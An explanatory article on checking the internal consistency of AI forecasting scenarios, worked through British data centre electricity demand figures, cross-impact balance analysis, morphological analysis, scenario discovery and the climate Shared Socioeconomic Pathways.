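# Consistency of technology assumptions in AI forecasting scenarios

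## What does it mean for a scenario's assumptions to be consistent?

A scenario describes one possible future that follows from stated assumptions, and is not a prediction. Governments, companies and researchers write scenarios about artificial intelligence (AI) because they need to plan but cannot predict how capable AI systems will become, how many people and firms will use them, or how much hardware and electricity they will need. Most of these scenarios combine a story with a set of numbers. A scenario is internally consistent if everything in it can be true at the same time, and planners can use it only if it meets this condition. Checking for consistency does not require predicting which future will happen.

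Climate researchers have worked with the idea of consistent assumptions the longest. The preface to a workshop report from the IPCC (2023), the United Nations panel that assesses climate science, presents scenarios as plausible descriptions of how the future may develop, based on coherent and internally consistent assumptions about driving forces such as prices and the rate of technological change. Climate researchers call a scenario's drivers consistent when they vary together, or affect one another, in a plausible way. That covers cause and effect well, but AI scenarios also have other kinds of inconsistency, some as basic as arithmetic errors.

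Most of the examples below are about the future electricity demand of British data centres, the buildings that house the computers that run AI and most other digital services. Several British public bodies published figures on this demand in 2025 and 2026, and a parliamentary committee began an inquiry into it.

### Forecasts, projections and scenarios

A forecast states what someone expects to happen, usually with a probability or a range, such as "There is a 70% chance that British data centres will have more than 4 gigawatts of capacity in 2030." (A gigawatt, or GW, is roughly the output of a nuclear power station.) A projection shows what would follow from an assumption, whether or not anyone believes the assumption. For example, *Data centres*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), puts present British capacity at about 2 GW. If capacity grew by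 32% a year, it would reach about 6 GW in four years. A scenario also describes who builds the data centres, why, and what else changes along the way.

A conditional forecast is a forecast of one quantity assuming that a given scenario comes true, such as the chance that power prices rise by a fifth if capacity reaches 6 GW. Climate scientists do much of their work this way. Participants in the IPCC workshop noted that researchers assess the likelihood of a physical outcome under a given social and economic narrative, without assessing the likelihood of the narrative itself.

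People often confuse these categories. Clark and colleagues report the British government's figure that the country will *need* around 6 GW by 2030. That is closer to a target than to any of the four, and a reader who takes it for a forecast is assuming that the country will have 6 GW by then, which doesn't follow from needing it.

A scenario's storyline is its qualitative narrative of what happens and why. A driver is a factor that the writer assumes will shape the future, such as population, the supply of computing power, or AI adoption. A parameter is a driver defined precisely enough to take a value. For example, the driver "AI adoption" could be made into the parameter "the share of British organisations using AI in 2030". In *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, an essay on planning for catastrophic risks from AI, Katzke (2024) defines scenarios as combinations of parameters set to particular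 values, often with a narrative attached. A writer can start from either the narrative or the parameters, but the two have to agree.

Modellers also distinguish exogenous assumptions, which they set from outside, from endogenous ones, which the model computes. Take the electricity that data centres use in a year:

energy used = capacity × average share of capacity in use × 8,760 hours

A modeller can choose any two of the three unknowns, and the third follows. Someone who takes all three from outside the model, perhaps from different reports, will probably break the equation. Many inconsistencies arise this way, because nothing in a model forces outside numbers to agree. Calculating a quantity inside the model (making it endogenous) helps only as far as the equations are right. If a model's demand for data centres does not respond to the price of electricity, its numbers can add up even when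 nobody could afford to run the data centres it projects.

### Five kinds of consistency

A scenario is logically consistent if its assumptions don't contradict each other. For example, a scenario can assume that one company alone develops advanced AI and charges monopoly prices, but it can't also assume that this company is racing against equally capable rivals. Such a contradiction is easy to spot when the two assumptions appear side by side. It is harder to spot when they are in separate chapters, or when there are hundreds of combinations to check (486 in a study of European competition law that Katzke discusses). Analysts have systematic methods for eliminating the impossible combinations.

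Arithmetic consistency means that totals, shares and growth rates add up. Clark and colleagues report that by 2030 the capacity needed will rise threefold, from about 2 GW now to 6 GW, and the sector's electricity consumption should rise fourfold. These figures fit together if each gigawatt of capacity is used about a third more on average than it is today. That is possible, so the figures are consistent, but only with an extra assumption about utilisation.

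*Submission to the UK government consultation* (Matikainen and Chanda, 2026), evidence that two London School of Economics researchers sent to the parliamentary inquiry, contains an inconsistency. In their central case, 10 GW of new data centres go into operation, and they write that this would increase data centres' annual electricity demand by about 25%. Adding 10 GW to the existing 2 GW would increase it by about 500%. They presumably meant national demand, since 10 GW running round the clock uses 88 terawatt-hours (TWh, billions of kilowatt-hours) a year and Britain uses a little over 300 TWh. It looks like a slip of wording, but a modeller who copied the sentence would understate the increase in data centres' demand by a factor of twenty.

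Causal consistency, the kind that the climate researchers' definition describes, means that drivers move together in a way that makes sense. Matikainen and Chanda point out that data centres need uninterrupted power, which wind and solar do not supply alone. A scenario in which Britain builds data centres fast and burns more gas in the short term is therefore causally consistent. Another scenario might assume that British electricity stays as expensive as it is and that developers still build everything in the queue for grid connections, 50 GW or more. Witnesses at a June 2026 hearing for the Environmental Audit Committee's *Risks and opportunities to the sustainability of data centres in the UK* (2026) gave reasons to doubt that combination. Matt Evans of the trade association techUK estimated that powering the queue would cost about £75 billion a year, as much as the defence budget. Dawn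 Childs, a director of a company that builds data centres, said that her customers would rather build in the Nordic countries, where power is cheaper.

But the same hearing showed how much causal consistency depends on judgement rather than arithmetic. Oliver Hayes of the charity Global Action Plan accepted that much of the queue would never be built, but pointed to 1 GW sites already in the planning system and to some 20 GW of projects that the energy regulator, Ofgem, considers well advanced.

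A scenario's storyline and numbers are consistent if they describe the same world. One way to test this is to change the storyline and check whether the numbers change accordingly. Matikainen and Chanda's scenario passes this test. In their central case, gas supplies half of the power that data centres generate on site, and emissions reach 12 million tonnes a year by 2035. When they raise the gas share to 95%, emissions rise to 17 million tonnes.

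The British technology ministry, DSIT, provides a clear example of inconsistent assumptions. The government envisages a large expansion of AI computing, yet in July 2025 the ministry estimated that AI computing would emit only 0.025 to 0.142 million tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2035, according to Computer Weekly's *DSIT gets sums badly wrong on AI datacentre carbon footprint*. The government wants a grid that emits 50 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour by 2030. At that rate, the upper estimate corresponds to 2.8 TWh of electricity a year, or about a third of a gigawatt running continuously. For 6 GW of half-used capacity to stay within that estimate, the grid would have to be about nine times cleaner than the target.

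DSIT later corrected the estimate to between 34 and 123 million tonnes over ten years. The original figures seem to have been annual, so the comparable range is 3.4 to 12.3 million tonnes a year. That makes the correction roughly a hundredfold, not the thousandfold suggested by comparing the ten-year total with the original figures. Even with gas supplying only 5% of the power, Carbon Brief's *CO2 from UK data centres could be ‘hundreds of times’ higher* put the emissions of 11.2 GW of data centres at around 2 million tonnes, more than ten times the ministry's original upper figure.

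The fifth kind is consistency across users. Two ministries are consistent in this sense if they work from the same baseline, meaning the reference case against which each measures the effect of a change. For example, both might assume 6 GW of data centre capacity in 2030, with one planning computing supply and the other power stations. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told the Environmental Audit Committee that the 6 GW figure is the technology ministry's. When a parliamentarian asked the energy ministry in May 2026 how much capacity it expected by 2030, Shanks (2026), in *Data Centres*, a minister's written answer, called growth in demand "inherently uncertain" and promised to keep testing a range of trajectories. That range may well include 6 GW, so the two positions do not contradict each other, but an outsider cannot tell from these statements whether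 the computing plan and the power plan use the same baseline.

Scenarios can use the same number and still be inconsistent if they define it differently. Two analysts' figures for "data centre demand in 2030", for example, could cover different machines. NESO, which operates Britain's electricity system, counts only dedicated data centres and excludes servers in other commercial buildings. An Amazon Web Services witness told the committee that 85% of computing workloads still run on organisations' own premises.

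Analyses that use a common baseline also share its errors. The Climate Change Committee, the government's statutory adviser on emissions, uses government projections in its own baseline, according to Beyond the Vote (2026), a website that summarises parliamentary papers. If the projections omit something, the committee's advice will omit it too.

### How a technology drops out of a scenario

A scenario can pass all of these checks and still leave out a technology that matters. An omitted technology assumption is a development that a scenario or model leaves out, or holds fixed, without explicit mention. This commonly happens in three ways.

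A scenario's narrative may omit the technology. Matikainen and Chanda found no explicit reference to AI or data centres in the Climate Change Committee's Seventh Carbon Budget, which covers 2038 to 2042, and had trouble identifying which sector data centres would belong to.

A modeller may instead freeze technology at today's level. One way is to assume that data centres will use the same share of electricity in 2040 as they do now (about 2.5%, according to Clark and colleagues). Another is to assume that each computation will keep using the same amount of energy, although Childs told the committee that a decade of advances has already made computing ten times more efficient. The first assumption leaves out growth in demand and the second leaves out efficiency gains, so freezing technology can make a forecast of electricity use either too low or too high.

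The third way is to include the technology only implicitly, as part of a trend. *MPs launch inquiry into data centres' environmental footprint*, in Data Centre Review, reports a letter in which Energy Secretary Ed Miliband assured MPs that government modelling accounts for data centres through its projection of overall electricity demand, which reflects broader economic trends. In an earlier written answer, *Data Centres*, Shanks (2025) explained that the ministry's projections include growth in computing but cover broad sectors, with no separate estimate for data centres. Economists do something similar with total factor productivity, the growth in output that more labour or capital does not explain. Anyone who extends its past trend to 2050 assumes, perhaps without considering AI at all, that AI will do about as much for growth as earlier technologies did.

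Burying is the hardest of the three to argue about. Matikainen and Chanda think data centre emissions are probably additional to those in the carbon budget, while Miliband says the government's modelling already includes them. Without a separate line for data centres, an outsider cannot subtract the old assumption before putting in a new one, and risks counting the same demand twice or missing it altogether. Nor can anyone run a sensitivity analysis, because that means changing one assumption to see how far the result moves, and a buried assumption has no number of its own to change.

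### Consistency and probability

A scenario's assumptions are consistent if they fit together, whether or not the scenario is likely to happen. Suppose that every AI developer in the world stops training new models next week and never resumes, that orders for chips collapse, and that data centres' electricity use levels off. These assumptions don't contradict each other, and the halt in training would explain the other two changes, but very few people would think the scenario likely.

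A scenario that fails a logical or arithmetic check has zero probability as written, and one that fails a causal check is at best improbable. Passing the checks means only that a scenario has not been ruled out.

Detail makes the confusion worse. For any two claims A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A) ≤ P(A)

Writers add detail to make a scenario coherent and vivid, but added detail can never make it more likely. For example, a writer might assume that British data centre capacity reaches 6 GW by 2030, and add that many of the new sites burn gas on site while they wait for a grid connection. Many readers will find the two claims together more convincing than the first alone, because the second explains how capacity could grow that much despite the queue for connections. But every future in which both claims hold is also one in which the first holds, so the pair cannot be more likely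 than the first alone. Psychologists call the mistake of judging the pair more likely the conjunction fallacy. If each of five details has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the probability that all five hold is 33%, and for ten details it is 11%.

This is one reason to be wary of asking how likely a particular scenario is. Participants in the IPCC workshop thought that the likelihood of an individual scenario can't be defined, though they allowed that one can estimate a bounded range. They also noted that implausible scenarios can be useful, as in some studies of how the Earth responds to carbon dioxide. By the same reasoning, a modeller may deliberately hold AI at today's level to isolate its effect, as long as they state that assumption clearly.

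Katzke argues for using scenarios, even though they come without probabilities, because many of the largest questions about AI have no set of similar past events to draw on. Forecasters normally start from a base rate, which is the frequency of an outcome among such events. He also cites a 2019 forecasting tournament on AI progress in which the participants narrowly beat chance, and a later one in which AI experts and forecasters with strong records debated the risk of extinction for months without converging. Those results are now old and are weak evidence of how well people forecast AI today, but the lack of a base rate is a separate problem that practice at forecasting does not solve.

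Scenarios let a planner ask how a decision would turn out in each of several futures. The highest published estimate of data centre energy demand is seven times the lowest, according to International Energy Agency work that Matikainen and Chanda cite. If a grid upgrade pays for itself at both ends of that range, the planner can go ahead without a forecast. But a gas plant with a working life of 25 years may be worth building only if demand is near the top of the range, and to decide on it the planner has to forecast demand. Katzke accepts that when a strategy works in some scenarios and fails in others, someone has to judge which group is more likely.

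## How are contradictory combinations of assumptions found?

*Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2023) explains why experts can't find all the contradictory combinations by talking them through. In its example, ten drivers with three possible states each make 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. The ten drivers can influence one another in 90 ways, and in a typical study about half of those influences matter. A review of psychology experiments concluded that people can reliably keep track of about seven interacting items at once, and later research puts the number lower.

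Scenario writers avoid this problem by looking at only a few combinations, by ruling out pairs of states that can't occur together, or by scoring how strongly each driver influences the others and having a computer search for consistent combinations. An example with three drivers shows how the results differ. The drivers are AI capability (progress is slow or fast), adoption (low or high) and the supply of computing power, or compute (tight or ample), which together make eight combinations.

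### Two axes and four stories

Herman Kahn, the American strategist who created the modern scenario in the 1950s, thought that formal techniques got in the way of thinking about the problem. Planners who followed him developed an approach called intuitive logics, in which experts discuss the future and write scenarios by judgement. Its best-known success was at the oil company Shell, where Pierre Wack's planning team prepared managers for a jump in the oil price before the 1973 crisis. Consultants, some of them from Shell, later turned the approach into the two-axis routine that many organisations now use.

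The group starts from a decision it has to make and lists the drivers that could affect that decision. It ranks the drivers by importance and by uncertainty, picks the two that rank highest on both, and gives each one two opposite states. Combining these states gives a grid of four squares. The group then writes a story for each square and sets all the other drivers to suit the story.

If a group crosses capability (slow or fast) with adoption (low or high), it will write four stories. Whoever writes the "fast, high" story still has to decide whether compute is tight or ample, but the method doesn't require considering both. The group therefore leaves out four of the eight combinations without anyone having rejected them. With ten drivers at three levels each, it writes four stories out of 59,049 possible combinations. According to *N-factorial scenarios. A systems-theoretical approach to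 scenario-planning*, even the more sophisticated scenario designs often come down to two key factors.

With intuitive logics, people find a contradiction only if they notice that a story doesn't work. This test is unreliable because a skilled writer can make almost any combination of assumptions sound natural. The grid can also create contradictions. If fast progress nearly always brings high adoption, the square for fast progress and low adoption is doubtful from the start, but the group will fill it anyway because it is part of the grid. The method is still the most widely used outside science because it is quick and cheap, and people with no technical training can take part.

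### Striking out impossible pairs

Fritz Zwicky, a Swiss astrophysicist at the California Institute of Technology, wanted to examine every possible jet engine design, not just the few that engineers had thought of. His method, morphological analysis, lists the parameters of a problem and the states each can take, then keeps every combination as a candidate until someone finds a reason to drop it. From the 1990s, Tom Ritchey, then at Sweden's defence research agency, developed a computerised version for policy problems.

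In Ritchey's main step, the group judges whether each pair of states from different drivers can occur together. If a pair cannot, the computer deletes every combination that contains it. Ten drivers with three states each form 45 pairs of drivers, and each of those has nine pairs of states, so the group makes 405 judgements instead of checking all 59,049 combinations. Ruling out one pair of states deletes 6,561 combinations, a ninth of the total.

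Ritchey asks groups to record why they rule out a pair of assumptions. The two may contradict each other by definition, or they may be possible together in principle but very hard to believe given the evidence. Groups are also tempted to rule out pairs they find unacceptable, which is a mistake in a scenario exercise because an unacceptable future can still happen.

The AI example has 12 pairs. Suppose a group decides that fast progress can't happen while compute is tight, and finds nothing wrong with the other 11. This rules out two combinations and leaves six. One of the six is slow progress with high adoption and tight compute. Each pair in it is possible, but the combination as a whole is odd, because heavy demand for compute should bring more supply and slow progress should put customers off. A yes-or-no check can't record that a pair is possible but unlikely.

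Pairwise checks can also miss outright contradictions among three drivers, such as the capacity, utilisation and electricity use of data centres. Suppose a scenario has 6 GW of capacity, 90% utilisation and 10 TWh of electricity use a year. Any two of these numbers are compatible, but the three together are not, because 6 GW at 90% utilisation uses about 47 TWh a year.

### Scoring how drivers push each other

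Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle published the cross-impact balance method (CIB) in 2006. As Kemp-Benedict, Carlsen and Kartha (2019) point out in *Large-scale scenarios as 'boundary conditions'*, CIB starts from the same list of drivers and states as morphological analysis. In CIB, however, experts score how strongly each state of each driver promotes or hinders each state of every other driver, usually from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes). The scores have a direction, so the effect of compute on adoption can differ from the effect of adoption on compute. According to the Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)*, the scores can also come from a literature review or the analyst's own estimates.

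To test a combination z, the computer adds up the support that each state of a driver j receives from the other drivers:

θⱼ(s) = Σ C(zᵢ → s), summed over every driver i other than j

Here zᵢ is the state that driver i has in the combination, and C(zᵢ → s) is the experts' score for its effect on state s of driver j. The combination is consistent if, for every driver, the state it actually has receives at least as much support as any alternative:

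θⱼ(zⱼ) ≥ θⱼ(s) for every driver j and every state s of that driver

The computer repeats this for every combination and keeps the ones that pass.

The table gives an invented panel's scores for the AI example. Each score is the effect of the row's state on the column's state. The effect on the opposite state is equal and opposite, so a score of −2 towards fast progress is also +2 towards slow progress.

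| If this holds | Fast progress | High adoption | Ample compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | | −2 | 0 |
| Fast progress | | +2 | −1 |
| Low adoption | −1 | | −1 |
| High adoption | +1 | | +2 |
| Tight compute | −2 | −1 | |
| Ample compute | +2 | +1 | |

This panel thinks that fast progress uses up compute (−1), while high adoption pays for more of it (+2). In the combination of fast progress, high adoption and tight compute, fast progress gets −2 from tight compute and +1 from high adoption, a total of −1. The negative total means that slow progress has more support, so the combination is contradictory. The next table gives the same sum for each driver in all eight combinations. A positive total favours fast progress, high adoption or ample compute, and a negative one favours slow progress, low adoption or tight compute.

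| Combination | Towards fast | Towards high | Towards ample | Drivers out of place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, low, tight | −3 | −3 | −1 | none |
| Slow, low, ample | +1 | −1 | −1 | progress, compute |
| Slow, high, tight | −1 | −3 | +2 | adoption, compute |
| Slow, high, ample | +3 | −1 | +2 | progress, adoption |
| Fast, low, tight | −3 | +1 | −2 | progress, adoption |
| Fast, low, ample | +1 | +3 | −2 | adoption, compute |
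| Fast, high, tight | −1 | +1 | +1 | progress, compute |
| Fast, high, ample | +3 | +3 | +1 | none |

Two of the eight combinations, a stagnation and a boom, are consistent. The other six are possible, but the drivers' effects on one another would turn each into a different combination.

An analyst can also trace how the drivers influence each other by moving every driver that is out of place to its better-supported state, recalculating, and repeating. With fast progress, high demand and tight compute, the shortage slows progress while high demand brings in more compute, which gives slow, high, ample. The ample compute then speeds progress up again while demand falls, which gives fast, low, ample. Demand then recovers just as compute runs short, which brings back the first combination. The other three failed combinations form a loop of their own. These loops depend on moving all the drivers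 at once. If compute adjusts first, the shortage ends and the boom follows.

Suppose an economist persuades the rest of the panel that firms adopt AI at their own pace, regardless of how good it is or how much compute there is. The panel changes the effects of fast progress and of ample compute on high adoption to 0. It also decides that low adoption leaves chips unsold, so it changes the effect of low adoption on ample compute from −1 to +1. In total, the panel has changed three of the twelve scores.

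The stagnation scenario is no longer consistent, because the unsold chips push compute from tight to ample. The boom is still consistent, and so now is the combination of fast, low and ample, whose totals are +1, 0 and 0. The zeros are ties, and if the rule didn't allow ties, no combination would be consistent.

With the first set of scores, progress could be fast or slow. With the second, progress is always fast, compute is always ample, and only adoption varies. The algorithm worked correctly in both cases, but it cannot determine which scores are right, so the futures a planner sees depend on the experts' scores. Weimer-Jehle lists this among the method's limitations: CIB studies people's mental models of reality, not reality itself.

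Larger examples rule out even more combinations. In Weimer-Jehle's teaching example, an imaginary country called Somewhereland, 10 of 486 combinations are consistent. Kemp-Benedict and colleagues invented a small model of the world with drivers for trade, security and economic performance, and 4 of its 36 combinations are consistent.

### What the method found in the IPCC's storylines

Vanessa Schweizer and Elmar Kriegler tried the method on scenarios from the IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (2000), which thousands of researchers had used. The report contains forty scenarios in four families, each built around a storyline. One family, A1, has variants in which energy is fossil-intensive, balanced or mostly non-fossil. The IPCC's writers had considered consistency, stating that known relationships between the drivers made it impossible to combine numbers freely as a "modeler's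 choice". But they had developed the storylines through discussion, without checking all the alternatives.

Schweizer and Kriegler (2012), in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, used CIB to score the storylines and rank a very large number of other combinations of the same drivers. The four main storylines varied widely in consistency. The IPCC's set also had too few scenarios in which the world develops in a highly carbon-intensive way.

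Schweizer's *Link Foundation 2008-2010 Energy Fellowship Report*, which describes an earlier version of this work, gives some idea of how much the results depended on the scores. Some very carbon-intensive futures, possibly with higher emissions than any the IPCC had discussed, were perfectly consistent and stayed so when she changed the scores. The IPCC's mostly non-fossil scenarios became much more consistent when she assumed that global environmental policy had a stronger effect on the energy system. So the finding that the IPCC's scenarios left out consistent, very carbon-intensive futures seems fairly solid, but the low consistency ratings of the cleanest scenarios partly reflected an assumption about policy.

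Schweizer also notes that global emissions had recently been tracking the highest rates that the IPCC considered. This is weak support for the result, because a few years of data are a poor guide to 2100 and emissions grew more slowly in the following decade, but the result doesn't depend on it. Schweizer criticizes the IPCC for presenting its scenarios as equally plausible while leaving out a type of future that was at least as internally consistent. Researchers later used CIB to rank about 1.5 million combinations while preparing the successors to these scenarios, the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways.

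### A language model as the expert panel

Fifteen drivers with three states each require 1,890 scores, and few projects can keep a panel of experts together long enough to produce them. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) instead used a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to simulate five experts discussing Germany's energy transition to 2050. The experts' specialities ranged from regulation to public attitudes, and Ross and Ross instructed them to challenge one another and not to agree too quickly. The simulated experts chose the 15 drivers, defined the states, and agreed on every score and how confident they were in it.

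Fifteen drivers make about 14 million combinations, so Ross and Ross ran 10,000 simulations rather than listing them all. Each simulation covered 2025 to 2050 in five-year steps. It drew scores at random around the panel's values, with a wider spread where the panel was less confident, and then added random shocks. Ross and Ross then used the same model to play ten stakeholders, including industry, unions and environmental groups, who chose one pathway from a shortlist of four. Finally, they used it to play three modelling experts, who turned that pathway into numbers such as emissions and carbon prices.

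The random draws test whether a pathway depends on small errors in the scores. Ross and Ross also kept more than 250,000 words of transcripts, so anyone can look up why the panel gave a particular score, which is far better documentation than most human workshops leave. But they didn't compare the panel's scores with those of human experts, or try the method on a past period to see whether it would have found what happened. They have shown that a language model can complete the process cheaply, but not whether its scores are any good.

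The random draws cannot settle that, because they treat errors as independent. With 15 drivers, each total is the sum of 14 scores. If each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3, the size Ross and Ross used for their shocks, many of the errors cancel, and the total has a standard deviation of 0.3 × √14, or about 1.1. If the language model errs by 0.3 in the same direction on all 14 scores, the total is off by 4.2. Human experts can also share a bias, but five characters played by one model share everything it learned in training. Ross and Ross mention that different models could play the experts, which would help to the extent that the models disagree.

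Ross and Ross warn that a combination can pass the CIB test and still not make a coherent story. Their own pathway may be an example. One passage describes a decisive shift in 2035, with emissions staying at a medium level until then, but another describes emissions falling sharply after policy tightens in 2045. This may only be imprecise wording, but an energy modeller would need to know which date to use. The panel's numbers also did not have to add up, since Ross and Ross leave checks such as whether sector demands sum to total energy use to an optional step afterwards.

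### Does elimination discard surprises?

Before the simulated stakeholders made their choice, Ross and Ross screened out pathways that had late rushes or large sudden shifts without a credible explanation. That may be reasonable for an energy plan, but in general, a method that removes whatever goes against the influences experts expected will tend to remove surprises, because surprises often go against those influences.

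In the made-up world model of Kemp-Benedict and colleagues, a one-point difference between scores assigned by judgement excludes rapid growth. Economic performance has four possible states, from decline to rapid growth, but all four surviving scenarios have either stagnation or moderate growth. Free trade, a moderate security stance and rapid growth would make a consistent scenario, except that rapid growth gets 2 points of support and moderate growth gets 3. Someone using a similar table to study AI and the economy could exclude explosive growth in the same way, without learning how close it came to being included.

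The loss matters most when the aim is to estimate a risk. *Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2022) makes the argument that a risk estimate should err on the high side, and that cross-impact methods without probabilities are therefore a poor fit. If p(z) is the probability of combination z and h(z) is the harm it would do, then

total risk = Σ p(z) × h(z)

Every term is zero or more, so deleting combinations can only lower the sum. The deleted combinations can have a substantial total probability even if each is very unlikely. If 59,000 of them each had a probability of one in 100,000, there would be a 59% chance that one of them came true. The paper's remedy is to have experts judge probabilities as well as influences.

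A simpler remedy is to keep the near misses. Weimer-Jehle's book describes how to admit scenarios whose inconsistency is too small to be significant, given how rough the scores are. In the AI example, two failed combinations have no driver more than one point on the wrong side of zero. One of them is fast progress and high adoption with tight compute. Anyone planning data centres or chip supply would want to examine that future, but the strict rule excludes it. However, keeping near misses doubles the number of scenarios here from two to four, and in a large study it can leave far too many to read. Ross and Ross's software can also report near misses, but their results do not include them.

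Kemp-Benedict and colleagues instead use tolerance to merge surviving scenarios that a modest disturbance could turn into one another. At the tolerance they chose, this reduced their four scenarios to two. Merging would suit an analyst who wants a short list of stable futures, but one worried about surprises would include scenarios that narrowly fail the consistency test.

Analysts can also add a surprise manually. Weimer-Jehle introduces a global economic crisis to Somewhereland as an outside shock and recalculates which scenarios are consistent. This works for surprises that someone has already imagined.

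After contradictory combinations are removed, scenario developers still have to choose which of the remaining combinations to present. The British government and the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, have each published only a handful of AI scenarios, and the scenarios in such a small set can easily be too alike. In *AI Assisted Scenario Building for Sustainable Development*, Carlsen (2024) notes that the vast majority of sustainability scenarios fall into six familiar types, such as business as usual and regional competition, and recommends measuring how far apart the scenarios in a set are. The simplest measure is the number of drivers on which two scenarios differ. The first AI panel's two scenarios differ on all three drivers, while the second panel's differ on only one. In *Telling better stories*, his analysis of Schweizer and Kriegler's work, Kemp-Benedict similarly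 concluded that CIB would be more useful alongside techniques that ensure diversity.

Intuitive scenario writing also leaves out possible futures. The IPCC's writers used no algorithm and still underrepresented a whole type of future. A group that writes four stories omits nearly all possible combinations of assumptions and keeps no record of them. With cross-impact balance analysis (CIB), an analyst can at least see which score ruled out a combination and dispute it.

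Scenario discovery, which Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert set out in 2010, does not rule out combinations of assumptions in advance. The analyst tests a plan by running a quantitative model thousands of times with widely varying inputs, including unlikely ones, and marks the runs in which the plan fails. An algorithm then looks for a simple description of the failures, such as a range for each of two or three inputs, and that description becomes the scenario.

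Suppose a company plans a gas plant to power data centres and runs 10,000 simulations, and the plant loses money in 1,500 of them. The algorithm finds that 1,600 runs combine slow data-centre growth with quick grid connections, and that the plant loses money in 1,200 of those. This combination covers 80% of the failures (1,200 of 1,500), and 75% of the runs that fit it are failures (1,200 of 1,600). The company now knows which conditions to worry about without having had to decide beforehand whether they were plausible.

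Some of the failing runs may combine inputs that could never occur together, so the analyst still has to check for consistency, but only after seeing which combinations matter to the plan. The runs can vary only the model's inputs. If a model of the electricity system has no input for AI, all 10,000 runs use the same assumption about AI.

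## How do the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways turn storylines into numbers?

Between 2010 and 2016, climate researchers developed the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), five descriptions of how the world might develop to 2100. They wrote a storyline for each pathway, then matched it with projections for population, education, urbanisation and economic output. None of the storylines deals with AI, but the procedure for turning a story into numbers would work for any subject.

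### Story and simulation

The procedure descends from "story and simulation", a method that the environmental modeller Joseph Alcamo set out for the European Environment Agency in 2001. A panel of experts and interested parties writes short storylines. A smaller team translates each one into numbers for the main drivers, and modellers run a simulation with those numbers. The panel then revises any storyline that conflicts with the results, and the group repeats the cycle until the storylines and simulations match.

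The storyline can include factors that are hard to put in an equation, such as trust between countries. Running the simulation then reveals inconsistencies that are easy to miss in the storyline, such as people eating more food than the world grows. Alcamo acknowledged that a different panel would probably write different stories, and that there is no rule for converting a phrase like "rapid technological progress" into a percentage.

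The IPCC's first scenarios, from 1989, were just four sets of emissions for climate modellers to use. *Scenarios* (2022), a chapter in a book about the IPCC, describes storylines as one of the main innovations of the set published in 2000, which Schweizer and Kriegler later tested for consistency. The set's writers placed four storylines on two axes, global against regional and economic against environmental.

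### Two axes, five storylines and a table of ratings

The SSPs again use two axes, but these describe results rather than causes. One axis is how hard it would be for a society to cut its emissions (challenges to mitigation), and the other is how hard it would be to cope with a warmer climate (challenges to adaptation). Their designers therefore had to work backwards from each combination to a kind of world that would produce it. For example, for the case where cutting emissions is hard but coping with warming is easy, they described a rich, well-educated world that runs on fossil fuels.

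Riahi, van Vuuren and colleagues (2017), in *The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways and their energy, land use, and greenhouse gas emissions implications*, describe the steps that followed. Large teams of experts wrote the narratives and checked their consistency by discussion. O'Neill, Kriegler and colleagues (2017), in *The roads ahead*, say that the narratives combine drivers in a way that fits existing research on how they are related. Groups of five to ten experts then wrote "input tables", which describe each element of a storyline in qualitative terms that modellers can use.

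The table below shows the five pathways with two of the ratings, both about technology. The ratings come from OECD economist Dellink's *Long-term economic growth and environmental pressure*, an early conference paper on the economic projections.

| Pathway | Cutting emissions | Coping with warming | Growth of the productivity frontier | Speed of catching up with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1, sustainability | Easier | Easier | Medium high | High |
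| SSP2, middle of the road | Intermediate | Intermediate | Medium | Medium |
| SSP3, regional rivalry | Hard | Hard | Low | Low |
| SSP4, inequality | Easier | Hard | Medium | Medium (medium low in poor countries) |
| SSP5, fossil-fuelled development | Hard | Easier | High | Very high |

The ratings ensure that every modelling team gives SSP5 faster technological progress than SSP3, but each team still has to decide what "high" means and how much faster to make it. This is the conversion problem that Alcamo described.

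Two storylines can also lead to the same number, so a reader can't infer the storyline from the number alone. In both SSP1 and SSP5, 92% of people live in cities by 2100. In SSP1 this is because compact cities use less energy, and in SSP5 it is because better technology makes large housing projects possible.

### Population and education

Demographers made one population projection for each pathway, dividing each country's people by age, sex and level of education. They assumed that fertility depends strongly on women's education. In SSP5, where schooling spreads quickly, the world's average education reaches roughly Europe's present level by 2050, families become smaller, and the population is about 7 billion in 2100. In SSP3, where schooling stagnates, the population reaches 12.6 billion.

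Three teams of economists then projected GDP, working with the demographers to keep their assumptions about education and ageing consistent. Otherwise, an economist could have given SSP3 a highly skilled workforce without noticing that the same schooling would have made its population much smaller.

### How the GDP projections treat technology

Riahi and colleagues chose the OECD team's GDP projections as the standard version for all five pathways. In the OECD model, a country's output depends on its capital, its workers and their education, energy, natural resources and total factor productivity (TFP). TFP is where most of the technology comes in. Each country has a productivity frontier, which is the level it could reach given its institutions and circumstances, and it moves towards that frontier by a fixed rule:

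Aₜ = Aₜ₋₁ × (Fₜ / Aₜ₋₁)^ρ

A is the country's productivity, F is its frontier, and ρ is the speed of catching up, which is higher in countries that trade more. Dellink gives speeds of 1% to 5% a year for the model's various drivers. If a country's productivity is a quarter of its frontier and ρ is 2%, its productivity grows by 4^0.02 − 1, or about 2.8%, that year. When it reaches half of its frontier, the growth rate is down to 1.4%.

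The frontier itself also rises:

ln Fₜ = country constant + g × t + an adjustment for regulation

The rate g is exogenous and the same for every country. The modellers choose it for each storyline, following the rating in the fourth column of the table. Because the frontier keeps moving, no country reaches it. If g is 1% and ρ is 2%, a country ends up about 39% below its frontier, growing at the same 1% a year. The speed of catching up determines how soon poor countries become rich, and g determines how fast productivity grows after that. For countries that are already rich, g is the most important technology assumption in the projection.

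The model takes g as an input, so neither the number of scientists nor spending on research affects it. Another of the three teams made productivity partly endogenous. In an update of that team's projections, Crespo Cuaresma (2024) makes productivity depend on the education of each age group and on the distance to the frontier, and estimates the strength of these effects from data on 171 countries between 1970 and 2019. This is less arbitrary, but it assumes that education and catching up will affect productivity as they did over that period.

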